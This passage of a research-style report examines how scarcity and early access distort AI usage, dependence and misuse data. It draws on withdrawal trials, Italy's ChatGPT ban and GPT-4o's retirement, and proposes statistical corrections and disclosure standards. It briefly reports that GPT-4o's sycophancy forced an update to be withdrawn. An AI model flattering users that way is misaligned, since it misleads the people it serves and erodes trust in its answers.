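Taking the model away tests dependence more directly. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked whether people had sent ChatGPT messages from any device.

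If most participants had been dependent, the longer break should have caused distress or disrupted their work. The researchers found no significant effect on mood or time spent working. People in the 14-day group became less lonely than those in the one-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and met more people in person. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally get from AI.

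Use didn't surge when access returned. Two weeks later, people from the 14-day group reported using AI less than the others. In the records that 326 participants shared, use didn't differ significantly between the groups. This is evidence against both a craving for AI and a large backlog of postponed work.

The trial would have missed the most dependent people, though, because it accepted only those willing to stop for $40 a week. Of the people in the 14-day group who completed the final survey, 81% had stayed off AI throughout, but they would have lost an $80 bonus if they had used it. Working time is also a weak measure of impairment, since someone can work the usual hours and get less done.

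Oh and colleagues saw more disruption when their ten participants went without language models for four working days. Participants put off tasks, accepted lower standards in their writing, and found ordinary web searches tiring. One said she couldn't have done a coding assignment because she had only done them with ChatGPT. She depends on it in practice if she needs to code, although she may never have had the skill to lose. Another compared the experience to living without a dishwasher, which sounds more like the loss of something valuable than dependence. Some also felt more ownership of what they produced.

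The two studies differ partly because Oh and colleagues chose people who already scored as dependent and asked them for at least five diary entries a day about moments when they wanted to use a model. Their study shows what withdrawal can feel like for such people, while the larger trial is a better guide to how regular users in general respond.

Both studies removed AI assistants altogether, whereas subscribers who lost Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 still had Opus 4.8. Someone could cope easily with losing Fable 5 and still be unable to work without any AI. Unplanned outages could provide further evidence, because nobody can rush to finish work before one. Oh and colleagues mention news reports of disrupted work during a November 2025 outage that affected ChatGPT, but these don't show how many people were impaired.

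### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority suddenly blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The block lasted until late April, which let economists compare Italians with people in neighbouring countries who still had access.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used data on more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered. That figure covers only software releases by people who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. They published a release on about 2.4% of days, and the ban lowered that by 1.2 percentage points. Their total activity didn't change significantly, nor did any measure for people who listed no organisation.

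The two economists have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which examines more than 36,000 users over the first four working days of the ban and finds no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of their output. Italians did close fewer issues (reported bugs or requests). The chance of closing one on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, against an average of 1.4%. Less experienced developers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days, and the effect then shrank. The economists suggest that ChatGPT may have been slowing these developers down with its mistakes or distracting them.

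*Beyond Code* (2025) also studied developers during the ban and estimated that their productivity fell 8.7% immediately after it began. Because the studies disagree about whether losing ChatGPT made programmers more or less productive, the 50% figure is poor evidence that they depended on it.

Italians also looked for ways around the block. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, rose sharply, as did use of Tor, a network that conceals where traffic comes from. This suggests that some people valued ChatGPT enough to make an effort to keep using it, but a VPN is easy to set up, so using one is weak evidence of dependence. The searches came from the whole population, so they don't show how many programmers got round the ban. Workarounds would also distort the usage data. An Italian using a VPN could appear to be in another country, so a developer that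 looked only at Italian traffic would overestimate how many people had stopped.

The ban is a limited guide to dependence in 2026. When it began, ChatGPT was only four months old, and programmers could still use other AI tools, including GitHub Copilot, which was built for writing code.

### The removal of GPT-4o

People had much longer to get used to GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default for 451 days. Its sycophancy had forced OpenAI to withdraw an update in April 2025. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed the older model for most users. People protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

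Attachment to GPT-4o can seem widespread or negligible, depending on whether one looks at the protests or the 0.1% figure. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten posts each, and were most frequent around the final retirement. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first days of the protest, which came from only 381 accounts.

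The volume of protest depends on how many people care, what share of them speak up, and how often they post. Suppose 100,000 people are attached to a model. In a quiet month, 0.1% post about it once, producing 100 posts. After a retirement notice, 2% post ten times each, producing 20,000. Posts have risen 200-fold, although nobody has become more attached.

OpenAI's percentage measures how many people picked GPT-4o on a typical day, whatever their reasons. If the total includes free users, most of whom couldn't choose the model, the percentage understates GPT-4o's popularity among those who could. For example, if 5% of daily users pay, 0.1% of all users is 2% of paying users. If each GPT-4o user picked it only one day in four, about 8% of paying users would have been using it occasionally. If ChatGPT had 100 million daily users, 0.1% would be 100,000 people, about 16 times the number of accounts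 Wu found protesting.

A small daily share also can't rule out severe dependence among the people who remain. It can't be equated with OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users may be unusually attached to ChatGPT, since that estimate covered every model in ChatGPT and some people may have chosen GPT-4o only because they liked its writing.

The posts contain some evidence of why people cared. Lai found signs of emotional attachment in about 27% of posts and of practical reliance, such as building work around the model, in about 13%. Among the posts in Wu's collection that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship and 28% said nothing else was equivalent. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that research on attachment supports reading the protest as grief rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. The practical complaints don't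 fit that reading well, because someone whose work suffers under a new model has reason to object even if they aren't grieving.

A threat of removal can itself raise both use and stated attachment. People have a reason to finish work with the model and save what they want from it, and loss aversion or reactance may increase their use further. They also have a reason to describe their attachment strongly, because that might persuade the company to keep the model. The August protest had worked, so people who protested in January had good reason to think another one might. Lai also warns that people write posts for an audience and may exaggerate their grief or outrage.

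Reactance shows more clearly in protesters' demands than in the attachment they expressed. Of the 31 posts that used coercive language such as "forced", 52% also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about lost choice. Expressions of grief or friendship were about equally common in both groups, at 13% and 14%. These figures can't show how much the threat of losing GPT-4o changed people's feelings, because one group had only 31 posts and there was no comparison with a time when GPT-4o seemed secure.

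OpenAI's 0.1% figure also can't show whether people rushed back to GPT-4o, because the company published it in the retirement notice, before anyone could respond. Daily use from then until 13 February would show this, but the record would be incomplete. Since September 2025, ChatGPT had been able to switch sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. Some of the most attached users may therefore have received fewer replies from GPT-4o, or given up on it before the notice.

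Those users' behavior after the retirement would be better evidence of dependence. GPT-4o remained available through the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, so a determined user could pay to use it there. But the API version that followed ChatGPT's own updates disappeared on 17 February, Wu reports, and the latest version left was from November 2024. Posting gradually declined after the retirement, but a count of posts can't show whether the protesters adapted, moved to another service or gave up hope.

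### Too much apparent dependence, too little real dependence

A developer that judges dependence by heavy use will probably overestimate it during an access window. Users rush to use the model while they can, which adds hours of use that won't last, and the threat of losing it prompts pleas and declarations that can look like symptoms of dependence. But the developer can also miss real dependence during the window, because a habit or a loss of skill may take months to develop.

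Suppose 100,000 people use a model during a two-week window. 10,000 use it heavily, but only 20 are dependent on it. After six months of ordinary use, 2,000 of the 100,000 use it heavily and 400 are dependent. If the company counted every heavy user in the window as dependent, it would report a rate of 10%, which is 25 times the later true rate of 0.4%. If it could identify the real cases, it would find a rate of only 0.02% in the window, a twentieth of the later rate. Correcting for the heavy use caused by temporary access would therefore remove the false cases but still miss the people who become dependent later.

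The two-week break from AI offers some evidence that how long people have been using it matters. Loneliness fell more during the break among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, while the time they normally spent on it each day made no detectable difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI may become a bigger part of people's routines over time. Loneliness isn't the same as dependence, though, and people who signed up early may differ from later users. The result is still a reason to doubt that a few weeks of intense use can substitute for a year of moderate use.

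Some people will already be dependent on an older model, or on chatbots in general, when they first get access to the new model. Their dependence could show up on the first day, but the new model wouldn't have caused it. If they lost access and calmly went back to the older model, the developer could wrongly conclude that they weren't dependent on AI.

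## How to correct or avoid the distortion

A developer can correct some of these distortions in data it already has, and can avoid others by changing who gets early access and on what terms. Weighting the data corrects for an unusual mix of users. To measure how scarcity changes what people do, the developer needs an experiment, or at least usage records from the same people after the scarcity ends.

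### Weighting an unusual mix of users

Pollsters correct unrepresentative samples with a method called post-stratification. They divide the population into cells, such as women over 65 with a degree, and estimate the outcome in each cell from the people they reached. They then average the estimates, weighting each cell by its size in the population instead of its size in the sample:

population estimate = Σ *N*ⱼ*y*ⱼ / Σ *N*ⱼ

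Here *N*ⱼ is the number of people in cell *j* and *y*ⱼ is the estimate for that cell. A developer would weight each cell of early users by its expected share of ordinary use. This removes the composition effect, the first sum in the two-part formula, if the early users in each cell are typical of that cell.

Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2015), in *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, tried this on an extreme sample. They polled Xbox users over the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election and collected about 750,000 responses from 346,000 people. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of voters, and people under 30 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of voters. The raw responses pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, but he lost the election.

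The researchers divided people by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote, which produced 176,256 cells with an average of about two respondents each. Because the cells had so few respondents, they used a statistical model that estimates sparse cells partly from data on similar ones. They took the cell sizes from exit polls at the previous election. On the day before the vote, their estimate was within 0.6 percentage points of the result. Even for women aged 65 and over, who are not typical Xbox players, the estimate was within about one percentage point of the exit poll.

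Elections suit this method unusually well. A person's party and past vote strongly predict their next vote, and *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) lists such predictors among the method's requirements. A developer knows each account's age, plan and product, which should help predict how often the model succeeds. These details probably predict misuse much less well, because attackers try to look like ordinary customers. Pollsters also learn the true result on election day, whereas a developer may never learn the true misuse rate. *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015), which uses the Xbox polls as an example, raises the more basic objection that samples of volunteers lack the theoretical foundation of random samples, so their margins of error have no clear meaning.

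Weighting can also reveal that an apparent change in behaviour is a change in who took part. When Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) adjusted the Xbox data for party affiliation as well as demographics, they found that much of the movement in the polls came from Democrats and Republicans responding at different rates, and little from people changing their minds. A developer that sees coding requests surge before a deadline should likewise check whether programmers have become a larger share of its active users.

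The hypothetical preview below shows how the correction works and where it stops.

| Group | Preview share | Failures per 1,000 conversations | Expected ordinary share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 70% | 4 | 20% |
| Office workers | 30% | 12 | 50% |
| Students | 0% | Unknown | 30% |

The raw failure rate is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 12 = 6.4 per 1,000. With the expected shares, the combined rate for programmers and office workers is (0.2 × 4 + 0.5 × 12) / 0.7, or about 9.7. But the rate for all users is 6.8 + 0.3*x*, where *x* is the students' rate. If *x* is 5, the overall rate is 8.3, and if *x* is 40, it is 18.8. Reweighting can't estimate *x*, because the data includes no students. The developer would need evidence from another source, such as replaying students' old conversations through the new model.

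Weighting doesn't correct for changes in how people use the model under a cap either. Suppose a tight cap made people write more careful prompts, and failures are 50% more common in ordinary use. The actual failure rate for programmers and office workers would then be about 14.6, but the weighted estimate would still be 9.7.

The calculation takes little effort, but it makes the estimate less precise. Statisticians measure the loss with an effective sample size, (Σ*a*)² / Σ*a*², where *a* is the weight on each conversation. In this example, 10,000 preview conversations would give about as precise an estimate as 5,500 unweighted ones, because the correction gives so much weight to the office workers.

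User ratings need a further correction because people choose when to leave them. If 900 of 1,000 replies are good, and users rate 1% of the good replies and 9% of the bad ones, the developer gets nine thumbs up and nine thumbs down. It would get the same counts if only 500 replies were good and users rated 1.8% of all replies, so it can't tell from the ratings alone whether the model is good or mediocre.

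Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) simulated this problem in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, using a public set of replies that GPT-4 had scored. A plain average of the ratings missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. Statistical corrections by topic still missed it by 22 to 33 points. Adding rough information about how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond cut the error to between 4 and 13 points. Real users may be harder to describe than simulated ones. A developer could estimate these response rates by asking a random sample of users to rate a reply, though some would ignore the request.

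### Lotteries and random deadlines

When a new model has more applicants than places, the developer can admit people by lottery. Those admitted and those still waiting will then differ only by chance, so later differences between them come from having access. The developer could survey both groups about dependence, or compare how much they use an older model. But the people still waiting leave no logs on the new model, so a lottery alone can't show how scarcity affects its use.

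Admitting people from the waitlist by lottery makes the early logs typical of the whole list instead of the people who joined first. But everyone on the list chose to apply, so the logs still won't represent the public. For that, the developer would have to invite people at random from all its users, or reserve some places for groups that the preview would otherwise miss. Even 500 randomly chosen free users would provide some data for a weighted estimate. Random invitations aren't an option for a model that the developer considers too dangerous for unvetted people.

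To isolate the behaviour effect, the developer has to vary the terms of access at random. It could tell a random third of users that their access ends on Friday, another third that it ends a week later, and the rest that they can keep the model. On Thursday, all three groups would have the same model, safeguards and competing products. If the people facing Friday's deadline had twice as many conversations as those who can keep the model, the deadline caused the difference. Randomly assigned usage caps would similarly show which tasks people drop when they can use the model less. Random assignment would avoid the main weakness of comparing Fable 5's Max and Pro subscribers, who chose their own plans.

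No AI developer appears to have published an experiment of this kind, and several problems could distort its results. Colleagues given different deadlines may share an account, so a developer may have to assign whole organisations to the same terms. People assigned a tight cap may leave for a competitor, and those who stay will be those who minded it least. The developer should therefore count everyone in their original group, including people who left. It must also keep to the deadlines it announces, or users will stop believing them.

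Fairness is a weak objection to a lottery, because somebody has to wait when there are too few places, and a queue favours people who follow AI news. The developer can admit an applicant with an urgent need, such as a hospital under cyberattack, without a draw and leave it out of the comparison.

Random deadlines are harder to defend, because subscribers who pay the same price would get different amounts of access. Claude subscribers complained when they all faced the same deadline, and would have had more reason to complain if their colleagues had got an extra week. The developer could give everyone the same number of days and randomise only the start date, but then the people closest to their deadline would also have had the model longest, making it hard to separate the deadline's effect from fading novelty. A cleaner option is to keep the random deadlines and later compensate subscribers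 who got less time, without announcing the compensation in advance. Developers may still refuse to run the experiment, since business customers want predictable terms and a rival may offer them.

### How large the experiment must be

A company can limit the complaints by experimenting on a small share of its users, but rare outcomes require a great deal of data. Suppose the developer wants to know whether a deadline raises misuse from *p*₁ = 10 per 100,000 conversations to *p*₂ = 20. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, and accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none. The number of conversations needed in each group, or arm, is approximately

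*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The result is about 235,000 conversations per arm, of which about 24 would be harmful in one arm and 47 in the other.

This assumes independent conversations and perfect detection. The table shows how the requirement changes under other assumptions, using the earlier correction for clustering.

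| What the developer wants to detect | Conversations per arm |
|---|---|
| Success rate rises from 70% to 75% | 1,250 |
| Misuse rises from 10 to 20 per 100,000 | 235,000 |
| Same, with 20 conversations per user and a correlation of 0.01 | 280,000 |
| Same, with 1,000 conversations per organisation and a correlation of 0.01 | 2.6 million |
| Same, with independent conversations but only half of misuse detected | 470,000 |
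| Same, with all misuse detected but 0.1% of harmless conversations flagged | 1.8 million |
| Misuse rises from 10 to 12 per 100,000 | 4.3 million |

A small preview could measure how a cap affects success rates, because they are high enough for a few thousand conversations to be informative. It couldn't detect a doubling of misuse among large organisations. That would take 2.6 million conversations in each arm of the experiment, or about 2,600 organisations at 1,000 conversations each, and Project Glasswing had about 200 in total. A big consumer service could gather enough data in days, but only if it lets ordinary consumers use the model.

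### Following the same users for longer

A developer that can't randomise can still track usage after the deadline. If access continues, it should follow the same accounts until their weekly use settles, so that it captures both the rush and any dip afterwards. If access ends, it can check whether people take the same work to another of its models. This requires little beyond waiting and keeping the records long enough, but the developer can't see people who move to a competitor.

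Companies that run experiments on websites have the same difficulty with novelty effects, in which people use a new feature heavily at first and then lose interest. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which Microsoft replaced a button for its Outlook.com email service on the MSN home page with one that opened a separate Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, but the increase shrank rapidly each day. The researchers believe people kept clicking because they expected the old button. Microsoft stopped the experiment early because the extra clicks probably reflected confusion rather than interest. Extra messages to a new AI model may similarly come from people rephrasing a request after an answer that didn't address it.

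Sadeghi and colleagues use difference-in-differences to estimate how much of an effect fades, comparing people with and without the feature at two times. In a hypothetical AI example, people with a new model have 30 conversations in the first week and people without it have 20. By the sixth week, the figures are 24 and 21. The gap has fallen from 10 to 3, so 7 of the 10 extra conversations were temporary. The estimate is wrong if something seasonal affects only one group, such as an exam period that sends students to the new model.

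Another design avoids the seasonal problem by giving a randomly chosen group access later. When that group joins, the developer compares its use with that of people who have had the model from the start. Both groups use the same model in the same week and differ only in their experience with it. According to Sadeghi and colleagues, companies usually reserve this design for a few experiments because it needs many users and changes to the system that assigns them. A developer with a staged rollout could adopt it with fairly little extra work by choosing at random who joins at each step.

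Sadeghi and colleagues also caution against studying only people who return every day, because they are likely to be the most loyal users. If a user is absent for a week, the developer should count that week as zero conversations instead of dropping the user from the average.

A developer that has run many experiments may be able to forecast the long-run effect instead of waiting for it. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) proposes predicting it from the results of a new experiment's first days and the daily results of completed experiments, without data on individuals. This method could suit routine changes to a chatbot. It would work less well for frontier releases, since a company makes only a few a year, usually with different access terms and no randomly chosen comparison group.

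The days sampled affect usage data even when users aren't reacting to scarcity. Anthropic's Economic Index report of June 2026 found that personal use made up around 35% of conversations in Claude's chat and Cowork products on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Earlier editions each used a single seven-day sample, while this one sampled conversations continuously.

Fable 5's first window, in June, ran from a Tuesday to a Friday, while the second, from 8 to 12 July, included three weekdays and a weekend. If each day had the same number of conversations and followed the usual pattern, personal use would have been 35% in the June window and about 41% in the July one, even if nobody's habits had changed. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) describes a related problem, in which experiments that begin at a weekend can produce a trend that closely resembles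 fading novelty.

Comparing whole weeks solves the weekend problem, but a single week can still be unusual. On 14 April, just before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. They stayed about as common on the 15th and dropped sharply on the 16th. A developer that sampled only that week would greatly overestimate how much tax advice the model gives. Sampling several weeks spread over the year would be safer, but a frontier model may be out of date before the year ends.

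### Sampling for rare misuse

Misuse remains hard to find in the logs even when the developer observes usage for longer. If 100 of a million conversations are harmful and reviewers can check 10,000, a simple random sample will contain one harmful conversation on average, and more than a third of such samples will contain none.

Stratified sampling lets reviewers check a larger share of suspicious conversations, then weights the results to correct for this. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are harmful, and an automatic risk score flags 10,000 conversations that include 80 of the harmful ones. Reviewers check a random 5,000 of the flagged conversations and a random 5,000 of the other 990,000. Each flagged conversation had a 1-in-2 chance of being checked, so every harmful one they find there counts as 2, while each of the others had a 1-in-198 chance, so a harmful one counts as 198. Over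 many samples, the estimates average 100, the correct total.

The estimate from any one sample may be far off. About nine times in ten, reviewers find nothing harmful in the less suspicious group, and the estimate is close to 80. The rest of the time, they usually find one harmful conversation in that group, which raises the estimate to nearly 280. The typical error (the standard deviation) is about 64, compared with 100 for a simple random sample. It would be only about 17 if the risk score had picked out 99 of the harmful conversations. The method is therefore most precise for misuse that the developer already knows how to recognise, but unlike a count of safety flags, it also has some chance of finding the rest.

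Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has used a version of this method daily for more than a year to estimate how often people see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that samples drawn using risk scores contained 6 to 11 times as many violations. The scores affect only an item's chance of selection, and even the item with the lowest score can be selected. In simulations, a worse risk score made the estimates less precise but did not bias them. Relying too heavily on the score made the estimates worse, because a few items with very large weights dominated them.

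A language model labels Pinterest's samples, so false alarms are a problem here too. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction, which rearranges the earlier formula for a measured misuse rate. With *s* again the share of violations caught and *f* the share of acceptable items wrongly flagged,

true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

With a true misuse rate of 0.01%, *s* at 90% and *f* at 0.1%, the measured rate would be about 0.109%, and the formula would recover 0.01%. But if *f* were actually 0.11% and the formula still used 0.1%, the measured rate would be 0.119% and the formula would give 0.021%, more than double the true rate. For anything this rare, people should check the positive labels before the developer relies on the result.

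Stratified sampling improves the count of misuse among the people who had access. It can't correct for who those people were or how scarcity affected them, so a developer would still need weighting or an experiment to forecast ordinary use. It also reduces users' privacy somewhat, because reviewers or a labelling model have to examine conversations that users may consider private. This is less of a concern for Pinterest, because much of what it samples is content that its users chose to post.

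### What a published rate should state

Outsiders can't make any of these corrections unless they know where the data came from. Whenever a developer publishes a rate of misuse, failure or reliance, it should therefore state who had access, what cap and deadline they faced, which channels they used, and which weeks the data cover.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Who had access | Paying individuals; no free users or businesses |
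| Cap and deadline | Half the weekly limit; announced end on 12 July, extended that day |
| Channels | Web and phone apps; no API |
| Dates | 8–12 July, including one weekend |
| Measure | Confirmed harmful conversations per 100,000, from 400,000 conversations |

The channel matters because people work differently in different products. Anthropic found that the typical chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. A failure rate per conversation would therefore mean something quite different in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork.

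Developers already have this information, so publishing it would take little work. If user numbers or planned deadlines are commercially sensitive, developers could give the numbers as ranges and leave out future dates. In 2026, OpenAI identified the kind of ChatGPT conversations behind its GPT-5.6 forecast, but Anthropic didn't say whose sessions it counted in Fable 5's launch-day trigger rate.

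Companies that follow the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, agree to monitor their models after release and to tell the EU's AI Office how a model has been used and how they expect people to use it. Neither commitment mentions the terms of access, such as caps or deadlines, or the weeks in which a company gathered its data. The chapter also gives "gradually expanding access based on post-market monitoring" as an example of a safety measure. A company could therefore follow it by using data from vetted users to justify admitting the public, without having to consider how the two groups differ.

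Article 72 of the AI Act requires monitoring after release only for systems the law classes as high-risk, and it doesn't require details of access. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance with a template for monitoring plans. That template would be an obvious place to add details of access.

Elsewhere, there is no settled standard to amend. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) summarised three workshops and 87 papers for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and found a lack of trusted guidelines for monitoring. One participant complained that people ignore the uncertainty in their measurements. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Tanjaya and Pratt encourage companies to share data on usage,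 policy violations and user feedback, and identify a lack of standardisation as a main obstacle. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments could request usage data, including the number of users and the sectors and regions they work in. A government could ask about caps and deadlines on access in the same request.

### When quick, biased data are good enough

Careful correction takes time, and a developer may reasonably prefer a rough answer today. Wang and colleagues make a similar case for the Xbox polls, arguing that a forecast has to be timely and affordable as well as accurate. They also point out that supposedly representative polls are flawed too. By one measure, the response rate for American telephone polls fell from 36% in 1997 to 9% in 2012, so the people who answered were probably unusual as well. Slow data on AI use can be just as imperfect, because a sample that takes six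 months to collect may describe a model most users have already abandoned.

Speed matters most when a developer is looking for faults and can easily reverse its response. If a bug harms 100 people a day, waiting seven weeks for a representative sample would allow 4,900 more cases. The developer can start fixing the bug after one clear report, even from an unusual user. It can also use early data to set a classifier's threshold if it will check the threshold again after general release, or to decide its first order for computing capacity if the contract allows changes.

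Biased early data are a poor basis for decisions that are hard to undo and depend on how often something rare happens. A company that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies, and one that removes a safeguard after a quiet preview may not notice the resulting harm for months. The same problem applies to signing a long-term contract for computing capacity, or telling the public that few people become dependent on a model. Weighting can't correct the data if they include no attackers or long-term users. If the developer can't wait for better data, it can keep the decision reversible by expanding access in small steps and leaving the stricter safeguards on.
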